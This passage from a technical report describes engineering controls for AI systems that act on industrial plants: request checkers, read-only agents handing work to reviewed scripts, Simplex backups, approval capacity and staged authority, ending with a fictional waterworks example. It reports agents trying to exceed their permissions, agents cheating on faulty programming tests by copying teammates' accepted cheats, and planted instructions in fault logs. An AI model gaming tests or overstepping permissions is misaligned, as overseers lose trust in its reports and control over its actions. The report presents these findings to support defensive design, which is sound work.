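A broker is more flexible. It is a server in the buffer network that collects plant data and answers queries about it, so the AI system never contacts a controller. According to ISAGCA's guide, the plant should push data to the buffer network and the office should pull data from it, with no direct connection between plant and office. ISAGCA also warns against simple proxies, which can pass an attack along with the data.

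*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes a broker of this kind in a testbed for making plastic parts. The testbed has four zones (the enterprise, the buffer network, the shop floor and old equipment), each connected through a single conduit with a firewall. An aggregation service links the old, insecure devices to the rest of the plant network, so other systems can use their data without contacting the devices.

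A broker can also limit the information an AI system receives. The mill could send the agent hourly averages instead of raw readings. It could also send fault codes instead of free text, which would remove one way for an attacker to insert instructions. But the broker connects to both sides, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to continue into the plant.

### A checker on the return path

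NAMUR's recommendation NE 178 describes a mechanism, called verification of request, for handling requests sent back towards the process. When an application outside core process control requests a change, a separate system tests the request before anything reaches a controller.

Zhao and colleagues built such a checker on one industrial computer and connected it to a modular laboratory plant. They tried one valid request, to run a stirring motor at 700 revolutions per minute, and seven invalid cases. The checker carried out the valid request and stopped every invalid one.

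| Step in NE 178 | What the checker does | Invalid case in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authentication and authorisation | Establishes who is asking and whether they may | An unknown user; a known operator without the right permission |
| 2. Request verification | Checks that the request is complete | A request with no description |
| 3. Mapping | Finds the plant values that would change | A kind of change that is not on the list |
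| 4. Propagation | Holds the request in a queue, by priority | An attempt to fetch a request from an empty queue |
| 5. Acceptance | Checks that the plant is ready | Key staff were absent |
| 6. Mapping verification | Calculates the new values and tests them | A value outside the permitted range |

The mapping step is especially useful for agents. The agent asks for a type of change, such as "motor speed configuration", and the checker looks up the address in the controller. The agent cannot choose any other register, and it does not need to know how the plant is wired. If one request changes several values, the checker applies all of them or none. At the mill, this would prevent a request from raising the boiler's fuel if the matching change in air failed.

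The test shows that the design can work, but gives little evidence of how it would perform with an AI system. People entered the requests by hand because the cloud connection was unfinished, and the test included only one invalid case for most functions. Zhao and colleagues also note that industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice.

The sample rules would need changes before the mill could use them. The rule for motor speed sets a maximum of 2,000 revolutions per minute but no minimum, so a request to stop the stirrer would satisfy it. The acceptance rule requires the equipment to be idle, which suits a change of recipe but not a boiler that runs for months. The queue also keeps its contents through a power cut, and none of the rules rejects old requests. A setpoint that was sensible before the cut could be wrong while the boiler is restarting.

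The design also treats an optimiser installed on the same device as trusted and lets it skip the first step. The mill should not make this exception for an agent, because its requests may reflect text that somebody else wrote.

A checker's replies can also reveal too much. Under NE 178, feedback should tell the requester how the request is progressing without disclosing how the plant works, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*. One of the laboratory messages revealed that key staff were absent. That would help an intruder who controlled an agent, so the mill should keep such details in its own log and send the agent a plain refusal.

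To count as a gate, the checker should meet two conditions from *VReAct* (2026), a design for verifying agents' work. The verdict has to come from a component separate from the one that produced the work, and the surrounding system has to enforce it. A checker that returns warnings for the agent to consider would fail the second condition. If the checker only compares numbers with fixed limits, the AI system stays in class 3.

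### Agents that hand work to reviewed scripts

In the last pattern, the agent decides what needs doing and a fixed script does it. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft uses this pattern to run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. Agents can read data about the equipment but cannot change the equipment. When an agent finds a fault, it passes the repair to a playbook, a sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook has permission to make the change.

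Every request carries the identity of the agent, the identity of the person it is working for, and the incident that led to the request. The agent can do only what all three allow. The system then checks the request at five layers:

1. whether the user belongs to a group that may use the platform;
2. whether this agent may use the tool;
3. whether it may use this function of the tool, such as reading a device's details but not updating its settings;
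4. whether the input values are acceptable;
5. whether the circumstances are right, for example that an incident is in progress and the request affects no more than ten devices.

Any layer can refuse. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and agents cannot even start that process.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes from more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions. Agents regularly hallucinated abilities and tried to use tools they did not have. The checks wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and 8.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, so similar checks could fit even a loop that runs every 250 milliseconds.

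The figure of zero covers only changes that broke the rules, so a playbook that an agent started for the wrong reason would still count as authorised. Malik and colleagues do not say how often that happened. They are also reporting on their own employer's system, and they describe its size inconsistently, as "thousands of operations daily" in the summary and 450 a day in the results.

Their description of agents as read-only also has an exception, because the detailed permissions let agents write to monitoring and software-development services, subject to each tool's rules. At the mill, a similar exception would defeat the purpose of read-only access if it let the agent write to the script repository.

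The pattern's safety depends on the scripts. The mill's ticket script was also a fixed program, but it would load any backup into any controller. A safer script would do one job on one machine, accept only a few inputs, and check the requester's permissions. Its reviewers would also need to know that an agent might start it at any time. The agent has class 3 authority if the script can only move a setpoint within fixed limits, and class 2 authority if a person has to start the script.

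Malik and colleagues also point out that the person an agent is working for must be logged in. At a mill, the agent may therefore be unable to act on a fault at night. Giving the agent a permanent login would solve this, but would also remove the link to a responsible person.

### From a security goal to a rule

Whichever pattern the mill chooses, someone has to write the rules, and the standard gives little help. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues that conduits need more detailed guidance on design and implementation. It proposes principles for building them and a flow chart for connecting zones with different security levels. The mill would often need such a chart, because an AI system's zone will seldom have the same security level as the boiler's. IEC issued guidance on connected industrial devices because many owners look at the IEC 62443 series and "wonder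 where to start" (IEC, 2025).

Medam and Quinelato describe a method for turning a risk assessment into rules on named devices. For each security goal, engineers ask what needs protection, who could reach it, and how a network device could stop them. They then place a rule on the path between the potential intruder and what needs protection, with a trigger the device can observe and an action such as admit, deny or quarantine. Each type of trigger also has a default that refuses anything unrecognised, and every decision is logged. Finally, the engineers check that each rule traces to a threat and that each goal has a rule or a stated reason for having none.

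They applied the method to a car factory where suppliers log in remotely and old PLCs accept commands from any sender. The assessment identified 37 threats and 24 goals. Thirteen of the goals were in scope, and 23 rules covered 11 of them. One of the remaining two concerned which records a supplier may read on a server it can already reach, which the application has to control. The rules first limit who may contact a PLC. A proxy in front of the PLC then allows commands that read values and blocks those that write them.

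Two kinds of rule in the example have no equivalent in the standards that Medam and Quinelato checked, and both would be useful for AI:

- If a user has valid credentials but a role that no rule mentions, the system quarantines the user and raises an alert. A newly installed agent could easily be in this position.
- Each set of rules carries the version number of the risk assessment behind it, and a set whose number is out of date may not take effect. The mill could issue a new number after every recount of reachable authority, so that old rules do not outlast the facts they were based on.

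Medam and Quinelato worked through their examples on paper and did not test the method in a plant.

### A sample rule

The following rule, an example written for this report, would let the mill's learned controller trim the boiler's air supply from its own zone. The numbers are placeholders, and the next section discusses how to choose real ones.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Source identity | The learned controller's own certificate, issued for one approved model version |
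| Permitted command | Write the air-trim setpoint on the boiler's PLC; no other writes |
| Value range | From −2% to +2% of the air flow that the PLC calculates |
| Rate | At most one write every 10 seconds, each changing the trim by no more than 0.2 percentage points |
| Expiry | Each command lapses 5 seconds after the controller signs it; the rule lapses on 31 March 2027 unless an engineer renews it |
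| Log | Time, identity, old value, requested value, decision and rule version, copied to a separate machine |
| Anything else | Refuse, keep the last accepted value and alert the operators |

Because the certificate is tied to a model version, a replacement model cannot send commands until engineers approve it. The rate limit gives operators time to react. The controller needs 20 writes to move the trim across its full range, which takes at least 190 seconds.

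An ordinary firewall cannot enforce all of this, because a Modbus command does not include a verified sender or a time of creation. The conduit also needs a checker that receives a signed request, tests it and writes the Modbus command itself. The firewall blocks every other route from the AI zone to the PLC.

### A permitted command can still be wrong

Suppose the oxygen sensor in the boiler's flue drifts and reads too high. The learned controller responds as if the burner had more air than it needs, reducing the trim from 0 to −2% in ten steps over 90 seconds. The conduit accepts all ten commands because each comes from the right source, within the range and at the permitted rate. Its rule can check the form and size of a command but not whether the command suits the conditions at that moment, so the burner may now have too little air and produce carbon monoxide.

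Adding conditions about the plant's state helps in cases somebody has foreseen. Pakala and Diedrich demonstrate this with a water tank in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*. Their checker refuses to close the inlet valve if the water is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. It can therefore accept a command at one time and refuse the same command at another, but only because an engineer thought of the water level beforehand. At the mill, a second oxygen sensor and a rule that stops the trim when the two sensors disagree would catch the drift described above.

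The checker could also simulate each request before accepting it. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier project did this with a digital twin, but the approach scales poorly because each case needs its own model. A simulation that used the faulty oxygen reading would repeat the controller's mistake.

A second AI system could look for problems that are hard to put into rules. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) allows for such reviewers in plant design but describes them as slower and less predictable than fixed checks. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent is not truly independent, so a human reviewer can use its opinion as evidence but is still needed. But the learned controller sends a command every ten seconds, which is too fast for human review, so the mill has to rely mainly on the 2% limit. Its combustion engineers need to establish that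 the burner is safe at both ends of that range before the rule takes effect.

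## Set limits, approvals and fallbacks for AI that can act

The sample rule lets the mill's learned controller change the boiler's air supply by up to 2% without anyone checking each command. Whether 2% is safe depends on how close the burner runs to unsafe conditions and how quickly the plant can react.

### Work back from the harm threshold

To set an operating envelope, engineers start at the point where harm begins and leave room for everything that could happen before the plant responds. For the burner, the quantity to watch is excess air, which is the air beyond what the fuel needs to burn completely. Suppose the boiler normally runs at 15% excess air, and tests show that carbon monoxide rises sharply below 8%. The lowest excess air the learned controller may aim for is

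L = H + e + r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| H | Excess air at which harm begins | 8% |
| e | Largest likely measurement error | 0.7 percentage points |
| r | Fastest credible fall, for example when a fan loses speed | 0.2 points per second |
| t₁ | Time for the oxygen analyser to register the change | 10 seconds |
| t₂ | Time to decide on a response | 2 seconds, if the PLC decides |
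| t₃ | Time for a cut in fuel to take effect | 8 seconds |

The result is 8 + 0.7 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.7%. Reducing the air flow by 2% takes excess air from 15% to 12.7%, so the sample rule's lower limit would suit this burner. If the analyser took 20 seconds instead of 10, the controller could cut the air flow by only about 0.3%.

The upper limit needs its own calculation because too much air creates a different risk, an unstable flame. The two limits need not be equal. Burners behave differently at low load, so the engineers should either repeat the calculation for each load range or use the strictest result everywhere. They should also check that the boiler won't reach its trip limits more often, since that would raise the demand on the safety system.

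Now suppose an operator has to notice an alarm, understand it and cut the fuel, which takes 60 seconds instead of the PLC's two. The formula gives a minimum of 24.3% excess air, well above the normal 15%, so the controller could not reduce the air. Even with no AI involved, a failing fan would take this burner past the harm threshold in about half a minute. The joint OT guidance warns that a problem can escalate before operators notice, as could happen on this boiler.

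CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend limiting how far AI can actively control equipment without a person in the loop. At the mill, that person can approve the limits and the model version, and decide when the AI runs.

The same guidance suggests that plants with more experience can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour. The mill should add anomaly detection but keep its fixed limits, because a detector that keeps learning from new data may come to classify a slow drift towards danger as normal.

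### The Simplex design

A fixed envelope must be set for the worst conditions, so it restricts a good controller more than necessary when conditions are better. The Simplex design gives an advanced controller more freedom by keeping a simple, verified controller ready to take over. A decision module monitors the process and switches between the two.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, while a slow, verified one stands by. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

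Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The decision module can still check whether the process would be recoverable after the command. It rejects commands that might make recovery impossible and accepts the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the first controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

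According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to be simple, verified and able to maintain or restore safety. It does not have to perform as well as the advanced controller. At the mill, the PLC's existing control loop could serve as the backup even though it burns more gas.

The design is sound only if the backup can still rescue the process when it takes over. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, state this condition using a set of safe states, here called R. If the process is in R when the backup takes over, the backup keeps it in R from then on. The decision module must therefore switch to the backup before the process leaves R, usually well before it reaches the harm threshold.

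Suppose the mill wants the learned controller to set the fuel as well as the air. The boiler trips at 44 bar, and stored heat keeps the pressure rising at up to its current rate for 25 seconds after the backup cuts the fuel. If p is the pressure in bar and v its rise in bar per second, the backup is certain to prevent a trip only while p + 25v is below 44. At 42 bar, a rise of 0.04 bar per second would take the pressure to 43 bar at most, but a rise of 0.1 bar per second could take it to 44.5 bar, so switching to the backup could come too late. A limit on pressure alone would not distinguish these cases. R must also leave room for sudden disturbances, such as a paper machine that stops and no longer takes steam.

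Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify:

- **Protection:** faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the backup or the decision module.
- **Timeliness:** the backup always runs on time.
- **Fault tolerance:** the backup works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed.

The first two need particular scrutiny when a learned controller runs on the same device as its backup, because a fault in one program could use up memory or computing time that the other needs.

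Worn or broken equipment can also undermine the design. R depends on a model of the plant, so a fouled heat exchanger or a damaged fan can make R wrong. Wang and colleagues add a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model and switches to the backup when the difference is too large. But they assume in their proofs that the sensors and actuators work. A pressure sensor that reads two bar low would give both the decision module and the backup a false reading, so the mill would still need a second sensor.

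*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments using Simplex on a wheeled robot with a controller trained by imitation. The backup kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

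Jäger and colleagues concentrate on the drawbacks of too much caution. Overestimating R makes the design unsafe, but if engineers underestimate it, the backup takes over too early and the plant loses the benefit of the advanced controller. They reduce this loss by calculating R for the current conditions and offering several backups. They also considered safety filters, which correct each command instead of handing over control. Near a limit, a filter may switch on and off rapidly, which on a boiler would wear out the air damper. Engineers should expect finding R to take much more effort for a boiler than for the robot, whose motion can be described in a few equations.

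Returning control to the AI also needs a rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to keep control long enough for the system to settle. The mill could require ten minutes of steady operation and an operator's consent before switching back. After a third switch to the backup in one shift, it could keep the AI off until an engineer has found the cause.

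### How many approvals can one person give?

For actions that can wait, the mill can rely on a person's approval. Like a pump, an approval step has a capacity. The load on one reviewer is

load = requests per hour × minutes per decision ÷ 60

If the load is above 1, the queue grows without end, but delays become long well before the load reaches 1. When requests arrive at random and decision times also vary randomly, the average time from request to decision is the average decision time divided by (1 − load). A supervisor who gets six requests an hour and spends four minutes on each has a load of 0.4, and an answer takes about seven minutes. At 12 requests an hour, the load is 0.8 and an answer takes 20 minutes, so doubling the requests triples the delay.

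| Request | Per hour | Minutes per decision | Load | How long the plant can wait | Can a person approve each one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent's work order | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | Days | Yes |
| New steam pressure for the next shift | 1 | 10 | 0.17 | Hours | Yes |
| Learned controller's air trim | 360 | 0.5 | 3 | Seconds | No |

These are averages for someone with no other work. During a plant upset, 12 requests might arrive at once, and the last would wait 48 minutes while the same person also dealt with the upset. A request that nobody answers in time should lapse, and conventional controls should be able to keep the boiler safe without it. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default. They add that system designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could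 exempt itself.

Review capacity also affects review quality. A supervisor with one hour a day for 50 work orders has 72 seconds for each. If 0.8% of the agent's drafts are bad, the supervisor sees about 124 good drafts for every bad one and has a strong incentive to start approving them without checking. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI can reduce people's oversight and awareness of the plant, and that operators may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

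Cyberattack figures give some idea of how often people notice trouble unaided. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in the 2026 SANS survey, human operators noticed 20% of reported incidents and dedicated detection tools found 38%. Respondents found only 41% of incidents within 24 hours. Operators might do better with an AI system's ordinary mistakes, since attackers often try to hide, but these figures give little support for a design that depends on somebody noticing.

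The mill can measure how well its reviewers catch bad drafts. If engineers slip 20 deliberately bad drafts into the queue over a few months and the supervisor rejects 16, review stops about 80% of bad drafts. With 50 drafts a day and an error rate of 0.8%, one bad work order would get through about every 12 working days. That may be acceptable for pump inspections, but far too often for boiler settings. If the supervisor approves a test draft, the engineers must withdraw it before anyone acts on it.

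Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. A supervisor cannot confirm a pump fault from the agent's summary alone, even if the summary is plausible.

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes approve the wrong thing. Sha describes a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, which could be lethal in excess. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the pump correctly, so it has to be safe whatever the patient does. The mill should plan for approvers' mistakes in the same way by keeping the envelope in force after approval, so that a tired engineer who accepts 60 bar instead of 40 still cannot send that value to the boiler.

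### Approval by other agents

When human reviewers cannot keep up, another agent can do some of the reviewing. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They do not define either category, but their examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records. Changing boiler settings surely belongs with these, while ordering routine spare parts could count as moderate.

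In Vaid's experiments, agents had to write programs, and one of the tests for each program contained a mistake, so only a program that broke the rules could pass. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. The experiments are a reason for caution, but they do not show that AI reviewers fail. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, although it used the same model as the agents it was checking.

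Later agents could see the rejected cheats in a shared record, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. The reviewer blocked the bad work but did not stop other agents from learning the method. At the mill, if a scheduling agent finds that labelling a job urgent gets it approved faster, the maintenance agent may copy the trick even after a reviewer rejects it. Keeping rejected drafts out of the records that agents read might help, though Vaid leaves this for future research.

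Warnings work best before a bad example has been accepted. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, in which a reviewer can see a cheat by reading the code. A wrong pressure setpoint looks just like a right one, so the reviewer's success rate may not apply to setpoints.

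Adding reviewing agents helps less if they share weaknesses. Suppose each agent misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, two agents together would miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. But if 5% of bad requests exploit a weakness that all the agents share, two agents would miss about 5.3%, and ten would still miss 5%.

To make a reviewing agent reasonably independent, the mill should:

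- use a model from a different developer, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses;
- give the reviewer its own readings from the plant instead of the first agent's account of them;
- keep it from seeing other reviewers' verdicts or past approvals before it decides;
- keep free text from the fault log away from it where possible, because one planted instruction could mislead both agents;
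- run it under an account and instructions that the first agent cannot change;
- test it with deliberately bad requests, as with human reviewers.

An agent that meets these conditions can approve or block routine orders, but a person still has to decide on anything that reaches the boiler.

### Control code that an AI system has written

Under the default table, no agent may load a program into a PLC. An agent may still write one at an engineer's request, but the engineer checks it and loads it. The engineer should compare the new program with the old line by line and ask about every change the task did not require. After loading the program, the engineer should confirm that the PLC holds the version that passed review.

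Tests need as much care as the code, because an agent may write a program that passes them without doing the job. In Vaid's experiments, agents that cheated typically wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, encouraged this. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 in a group that did not receive it and had no teammates' work to copy. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The mill's engineers should therefore write their own test cases and store them where the agent cannot read them.

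Simulation comes next. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting with simple tests that engineers can repeat quickly, then moving to realistic equipment outside production, including real hardware. A virtual controller saves time when physical effects do not matter. On the Shenzhen sorting bench, it would not have shown how far a block travels after the conveyor receives a stop command, because that depends on the belt.

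A machine-checked proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, including those that tests leave out. The engineer writes down a property, such as "the fuel valve never stays open for more than four seconds after the flame signal disappears", and software checks a mathematical proof that every possible run of the program has this property.

But the proof covers only the property as written, and Sha's sorting example shows how easily people leave out a requirement. A program that deleted every item would satisfy the requirement that its output be in order, so Sha's checker also forbids adding, changing or deleting items. If the agent writes both the program and the property, it may prove a property that is true but useless. An engineer who knows the burner should write the property, or at least approve it before the agent starts on the code.

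The proof also doesn't cover the equipment. The valve may stick after the program has correctly told it to close, or the flame sensor may still report a flame after it has gone out. Jäger and colleagues used computer calculations to certify the region from which their backup could recover, but the certificate applied only to equations describing an idealised robot. They then ran a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the decision module had to predict, before testing the physical robot. A program with a proof should go through the same steps at the mill, and the separate safety system should remain in place whatever the proof covers.

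### When to return to conventional automation

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to systems without AI. For the learned controller, some thresholds should act at once:

- a command is missing or late;
- the two oxygen sensors disagree;
- the conduit refuses three commands within an hour.

Other thresholds should detect drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes. The engineers could compare the model's predicted oxygen level with the analyser's measurement, and switch the AI off if the average gap over a week reaches twice its value at commissioning.

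Drift is much harder to see in a model that forecasts rare events. If the mill has four pump failures a year and the predictor catches 90% of them, it misses one about every two and a half years. If it drifts to 70%, it misses about one a year, and the engineers might need several years to be sure that anything has changed. They should therefore also check whether the vibration readings still resemble the training data, which they can do every day.

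The plant's fallback state needs as much thought as the threshold. The sample conduit rule keeps the last accepted value after a refusal, which is sensible for a minute or two. But if the AI has failed completely, the boiler could stay at −2% air indefinitely. The PLC should bring the trim slowly back to zero and continue with its own control loop. That loop also needs maintenance, because its settings may no longer suit the boiler if nobody has used it without the AI for two years.

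Conventional automation can also fail, leaving people to run the process by hand. In the 2026 SANS survey, 15% of practitioners said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, and Zorz reports that another 34% said they partly could. The question was about losing the central control system, which is much worse than losing an AI system that sits above it. A mill that keeps its PLC loops in working order can switch off its AI without running anything by hand.

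AI could still make the 15% smaller. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Many plants already depend on very few people, and 68% of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe risk. Hinton reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. The mill could run the boiler without AI for one shift a month, rotating the crews, and practise manual operation during planned shutdowns. It could also use these shifts to measure how much gas the AI saves.

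### Raise authority in stages

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents independence in stages and reducing it again after failures. This approach also suits the learned controller. The table below is this report's proposal, and its figures are examples. Like ENEOS at Yokkaichi, the proposal goes directly from typed recommendations to limited control.

| Stage | What the learned controller does | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to go back a stage |
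|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a simulated boiler | It stays within limits during faults that its developers did not choose | Not applicable |
| Shadow operation | Reads live data and sends nothing | Engineers can explain where it disagrees with the PLC, at high and low load | Live data differs from the training data |
| Advice | Recommends settings, which operators type in if they agree | Few rejections over several months, each with a recorded reason | Rejections increase |
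| Narrow envelope | Trims the air by up to 0.5%, on day shifts with an engineer present | Three months without an unplanned fallback, and successful fallback tests | Any command that would have caused harm without the limits |
| Full envelope | Trims the air by up to 2% at any hour | Yearly review of savings, fallbacks and refused commands | Drift passes its threshold, or a fallback fails |

After three months without an unplanned fallback, the mill can be 95% confident that such fallbacks average less than one a month. Showing that they average less than one a year would take three years without one. Testing the fallback matters more than waiting, because a controller that fails once a month does little harm if the backup works every time.

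For the maintenance agent, the mill can count drafts instead of months. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 consecutive drafts, the true error rate is probably below 1%, or below about 1.25% if the reviewer catches only 80% of errors. The agent would produce that many drafts in six working days, but it should also have to handle unusual cases, such as a fault log that contains planted instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise varying whether other agents are present during evaluation, and Vaid's results support this.

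A new model version has no track record, so the mill should move the AI system back to an earlier stage whenever the supplier replaces the model. The boiler's manager should sign off on every increase in the system's authority, but any operator on shift should be able to reduce that authority immediately, without asking permission.

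## Worked example: four AI systems at a waterworks

This fictional waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre (2 mg/L) to kill microbes. The water then spends an average of two hours in a 2,000-cubic-metre tank before going to customers. A PLC runs the dosing pump and adjusts its speed to the measured flow. An analyser measures the chlorine in the tank and sets off an alarm in the control room at 3 mg/L. The managers have decided that chlorine in the tank must never exceed 4 mg/L.

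The waterworks is considering four AI systems: a model that predicts pump failures, a learned controller that adjusts the chlorine dose every five minutes, an assistant that answers operators' questions, and an agent that writes work orders.

### What the limit of 4 mg/L means

The figure comes from a US federal rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2009) lists a maximum of 4.0 mg/L for residual chlorine, the chlorine still in the water after treatment.

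The rule applies to an annual average, not to single readings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a utility averages its samples for each month, and every quarter it averages the monthly figures for the past year. It breaks the limit only if that annual average is above 4.0. J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements*, a commercial reprint of the rules, has the same wording.

An annual average is far too loose a limit to protect the tank. If eleven months average 2 mg/L and the twelfth averages 20, the annual average is (11 × 2 + 20) ÷ 12 = 3.5 mg/L, and the utility still complies with this rule. The managers have therefore chosen 4 mg/L as a ceiling at all times, which is much stricter than the law.

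The regulations in EPA (2014) also let a utility raise chlorine above the limit for as long as it needs to deal with specific contamination. Operators must therefore be able to set a high dose by hand, through a route that no AI system can use.

### Where each system starts

The table gives the result of describing each system, choosing a default level, counting its reachable authority and drawing its zone.

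| System | Kind | Job | Starting level | Reachable authority class | Zone and conduits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump predictor | Predictive model | Warn staff weeks before a pump is likely to fail | 3 | 1 | Monitoring zone; receives vibration readings by one-way export and shows warnings to staff |
| Dose controller | Learned controller | Adjust the chlorine dose every five minutes | 2 | 3, within limits it cannot change | Its own zone; reads flow and chlorine, and sends requests to the dosing PLC through a checker |
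| Operators' assistant | Language model | Answer questions about manuals and past alarms | 4 | 1 | Its own office zone; reads exported copies and has no return path |
| Work-order agent | Agent | Draft repair orders | 4 | 2 | Its own office zone; gets fault codes from a broker and sends drafts to a supervisor for approval |

These classes are correct only if no forgotten script acts on a system's output. The assistant and the agent both run at Level 4, but they are in separate zones so that the assistant cannot pass requests to the agent unchecked.

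Real waterworks already use AI for similar jobs. South Korea's state water company, K-water, runs a plant at Hwaseong that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, nearly 11 times as much as the fictional one. Its AI calculates chemical doses with little human involvement, according to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background* reports savings of 14% on chemicals and 10% on electricity, though the chemicals figure is not specific to chlorine. K-water is now exporting the technology to a second Vietnamese plant, in Hanoi, according to 주 (2026) in *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*.

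The assistant's real counterpart is closer to the process than the table allows. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026) reports that the Korean company MakinaRocks is adding generative AI to the AI operating systems of 44 waterworks, for operators to use inside a closed network. The fictional waterworks would need a written exception to do the same. A closed network makes it harder for outsiders to reach the model, but it does not make the answers more reliable.

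Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* reports a supplier's description of agents that work with a utility's business systems and leave certain critical decisions to people. An agent fits that description if a supervisor must approve all its work orders.

### The agent gets a tool without limits

Six months later, someone gives the work-order agent a tool that sets the chlorine dose, so that it can prepare the plant for maintenance. The tool has no limits. The agent's reachable authority rises from class 2 to class 4, and the predictor's may rise too if its warnings start the agent automatically.

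Suppose a technician leaves out the decimal point in "2.0" when writing in the fault log, and the agent sets the dose to 20 mg/L. Half the tank's volume flows through it each hour. If the water mixes completely and chlorine decay is ignored, the concentration C changes at a rate of 0.5 × (20 − C) per hour. Starting from 2 mg/L, it follows

C(t) = 20 − 18·exp(−0.5t)

where t is the time in hours.

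| Time since the change | Chlorine in the tank | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2 mg/L | The agent sets the dose to 20 mg/L |
| 6.9 minutes | 3 mg/L | The alarm sounds |
| 14.1 minutes | 4 mg/L | The tank crosses the managers' limit |
| 36.9 minutes | 6.8 mg/L | Operators correct the dose, if they need 30 minutes after the alarm |

The alarm leaves operators about 7.3 minutes. In that time the analyser has to register the change, and somebody has to notice the alarm, find the cause and correct the dose. According to K-water's slides (Korea Green Growth Trust Fund, 2025), operators who set doses by hand took over 30 minutes to respond to sudden changes in water quality. That included laboratory tests, which operators would not need for a wrong setpoint, so the operators here might be much faster. But if they took 30 minutes, the tank would stay above 4 mg/L for an hour and three quarters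 after they returned the dose to 2 mg/L, because the excess chlorine takes time to wash out.

A more sensitive alarm would not solve the problem. To give operators 15 minutes, it would have to sound at about 1.9 mg/L, which is below the normal concentration.

Switching off the agent would not help either, because the PLC would keep dosing at the last value it received. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes a related point in its title. At this plant, the stop procedure must cancel the agent's pending requests and return the dose to 2 mg/L.

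An automatic trip that stops the dosing pump would act faster than a person. If it acted two minutes after the tank passed 3 mg/L, the concentration would peak at about 3.3 mg/L. A boiler is safe once its fuel is off, but a waterworks cannot leave its chlorine off for long while it supplies water. If the chlorine did not decay, the concentration in the tank would fall below 0.2 mg/L about five and a half hours after the trip. Chlorine does decay in real water, so this would happen sooner. The trip therefore needs a second step that restarts ordinary dosing or stops the supply.

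### An envelope around the dose

The engineers now put a checker between all the AI systems and the dosing PLC. It accepts doses from 1.6 to 2.4 mg/L and lets the dose move by at most 0.1 mg/L in each five-minute update. The limits apply to the dose itself, not to each sender. Otherwise, the agent and the learned controller could each add 0.1 mg/L in the same five minutes.

The tank's concentration can rise only while the incoming water contains more chlorine than the tank does. The incoming water never contains more than 2.4 mg/L, so a tank that starts at 2 can approach 2.4 but cannot pass it:

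C(t) ≤ 2.4 − 0.4·exp(−0.5t)

The checker rejects a request from the agent for 20 mg/L, and a series of small increases can go no higher than 2.4 mg/L. In both cases, the tank stays at least 0.6 mg/L below the alarm level.

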